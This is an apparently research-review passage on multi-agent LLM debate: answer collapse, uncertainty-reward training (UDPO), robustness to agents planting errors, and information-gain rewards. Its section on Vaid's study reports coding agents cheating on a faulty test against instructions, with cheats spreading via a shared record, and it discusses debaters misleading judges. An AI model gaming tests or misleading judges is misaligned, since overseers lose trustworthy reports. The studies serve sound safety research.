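Keeping the initial majority answer is the same as voting, so debate beat voting by 8.5 points in the larger replay, unlike in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Part of such a gain may come from trying the question a second time, which doesn't require peers. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues let each agent revise after reading only its own previous answer. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, debate added 81 correct answers on 2,000 questions, and this private revision added 55. At medium effort, debate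 added 48 and private revision added 26.

Private revision left more ties than debate did. When ties counted as wrong, it was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate across 12 settings. When ties received the credit expected from a random choice, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of the benefit from peers therefore came from settling ties.

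More reasoning reduced collapse but didn't eliminate it. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b lost 2.2% of its correct majorities, compared with 3.1% at low effort, but it also corrected a smaller share of wrong ones. In all 11 combinations of reasoning model, effort and test, some correct majorities were lost and some wrong ones were corrected.

### Training agents to be more certain

In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) train the agents themselves instead of using a controller to limit conformity, and mostly reward them for agreement. They use "debate collapse" more broadly, to include any debate that ends in a wrong answer.

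They measure three kinds of uncertainty:

- Uncertainty within agents is how often agents change their answers during the debate.
- Uncertainty between agents is the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over the rounds.
- Uncertainty of the system averages three numbers: the spread of the final answers, whether anyone still disagrees, and how often removing one agent would change the result.

On grade-school maths, the system's uncertainty averaged 0.67 when untrained debates failed and 0.09 when they succeeded. The training method, called UDPO, turns each measure into a reward for stability and adds a reward for a correct final vote:

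reward = α × stability within agents + β × agreement between agents + γ × certainty of the system + λ × correctness

Agents that were less certain in a warm-up phase get larger weights on the first three parts and a smaller weight on correctness. The update resembles PPO.

The reward can be higher for a group that agrees on a wrong answer than for one whose majority is right. Suppose all four weights are 1. Five agents that give the same wrong answer throughout earn 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. If three agents keep the right answer throughout and two keep the same wrong one, the group's vote is right. But 60% of the pairs of agents disagree and the final answers are split, so the group earns at most 1 + 0.4 + 0.34 + 1 = 2.74. A larger weight on correctness would reverse this order, while the adjustment for uncertain agents makes the problem worse. The stability term also penalises a change from wrong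 to right as much as a change from right to wrong.

Even so, Tang and colleagues report large gains when five different models debate for five rounds. They adapted Team PPO, an existing method, to train the agents for consensus. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Untrained debate | Team PPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 68.4 | 73.6 | 92.3 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71.8 | 74.2 | 88.7 |
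| Common sense | 75.4 | 78.2 | 91.5 |

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the uncertainty rewards. Removing one at a time lowered maths accuracy to between 84.8% and 88.2%, but the ablation did not include a version trained on correctness alone, so ordinary training on correct answers might explain much of the gain. The untrained baseline also looks weak on maths, where a single small Llama model did much better in the role-training experiments by Li, Su and colleagues.

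Tang and colleagues tested robustness more directly by making some of the five agents introduce subtle errors on purpose. With one such agent, accuracy on maths was 54.9% for untrained debate and 79.6% for debate trained with UDPO. With three, it was 9.4% and 56.2%. Three agents form a majority, so the trained group could vote for the correct answer only when some of those three answered correctly or their wrong answers differed.

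The size of the remaining loss in accuracy is uncertain. Tang and colleagues report that an attack lowered the accuracy of groups of Qwen agents on maths by only 5.2 points, to 77.2%. But elsewhere they report 90.2% for such groups without an attack, which would make the loss 13 points.

They also tried debates of three, five and ten rounds. Untrained debate rose from 64.2% to 70.5% on maths, with smaller gains from the later rounds, and UDPO kept a large lead at every length. They do not say whether they retrained the agents for each length, so the results may not show that agents can handle debate lengths they were not trained on.

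Training on uncertainty could also make uncertainty a less reliable warning sign. In the audit by Li and colleagues, initial disagreement came before both losses and corrections. Agents that learn to agree early would disagree less whether or not they were right. Counting the four outcomes before and after training would show whether UDPO mainly prevents losses, adds corrections or improves the first answers.

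### Cheating that spreads without training

Peers can change how an agent behaves as well as what it answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests. An agent could fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong value.

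In most of the 17 experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

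The record may have served as permission to cheat, as an example of a method that worked, or as both. The effect of the labels supports the permission explanation, but the example explanation is also plausible because the cheat was the only visible code that passed every test. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid kept every model's weights fixed, so the experiments show how agents respond to what they read rather than what they learn permanently. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not.

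For debaters with trained weights, the experiments mainly show that tests of a single agent can miss behaviour that appears in a group. They do not show whether debate training makes agents more or less likely to copy a cheat, which probably depends on what the training rewards. If a judge or a faulty test accepts the cheat, the training update would reinforce copying it, and judge exploitation would spread between peers. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats cause lasting misbehaviour when they enter a training set.

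### Rewarding information instead of persuasion

Rewarding debaters differently might make them useful to unfamiliar partners. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that both usual incentives are flawed. Debaters rewarded for winning may mislead the judge, and debaters that seek consensus may hide a disagreement the judge needs to see. They propose rewarding information gain, which is how much a message reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, given the earlier messages.

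Suppose a judge starts undecided between two answers, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. One debater always persuades the judge to put 90% on its assigned side, which is right half the time. Its messages carry no information because they are equally convincing whether its side is right or wrong. A second debater also moves the judge to 90% on one answer, but that answer is right nine times out of ten. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the second debater's messages provide 0.53 bits of information.

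A trainer could score each message by how much it changes the logarithm of the judge's probability for the correct answer. In the example, the second debater would average +0.53 bits and the first −0.74. But computing this score requires knowing the correct answer, and adversarial debate is supposed to work without it. If another model estimated the score instead, the debaters could learn to exploit its mistakes.

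Chen and colleagues also give a proof that their kind of debate is at least as accurate as the other two, but their definitions favour this result. They assess competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but assess their own kind and the remaining kind at the best one. The proof shows that competition can produce empty arguments, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

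The experiments used prompts instead of training. The prompts asked debaters to add missing points, support claims with exact quotations, look for flaws in their own claims and state their confidence. The debaters' task was to find errors in GPT-4's responses. Their performance was scored with F2, a measure out of 100 that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini debating with Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.5 under these prompts, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0.

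Even with the new prompts, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with a weaker partner than it did alone. It scored 79.4 when paired with Mistral Small, which averaged 62.4 on its own.

Chen and colleagues leave training on information gain to future work. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a related method in which one model plays every member of a team. The trainer samples several replies at each turn and rewards useful statements, useful requests and accurate private answers. It credits each statement separately, so a helpful fact can earn reward even if the rest of the message is repetitive. The agents cooperate, so this setup does not test whether an information reward would stop opposing debaters from misleading a judge.
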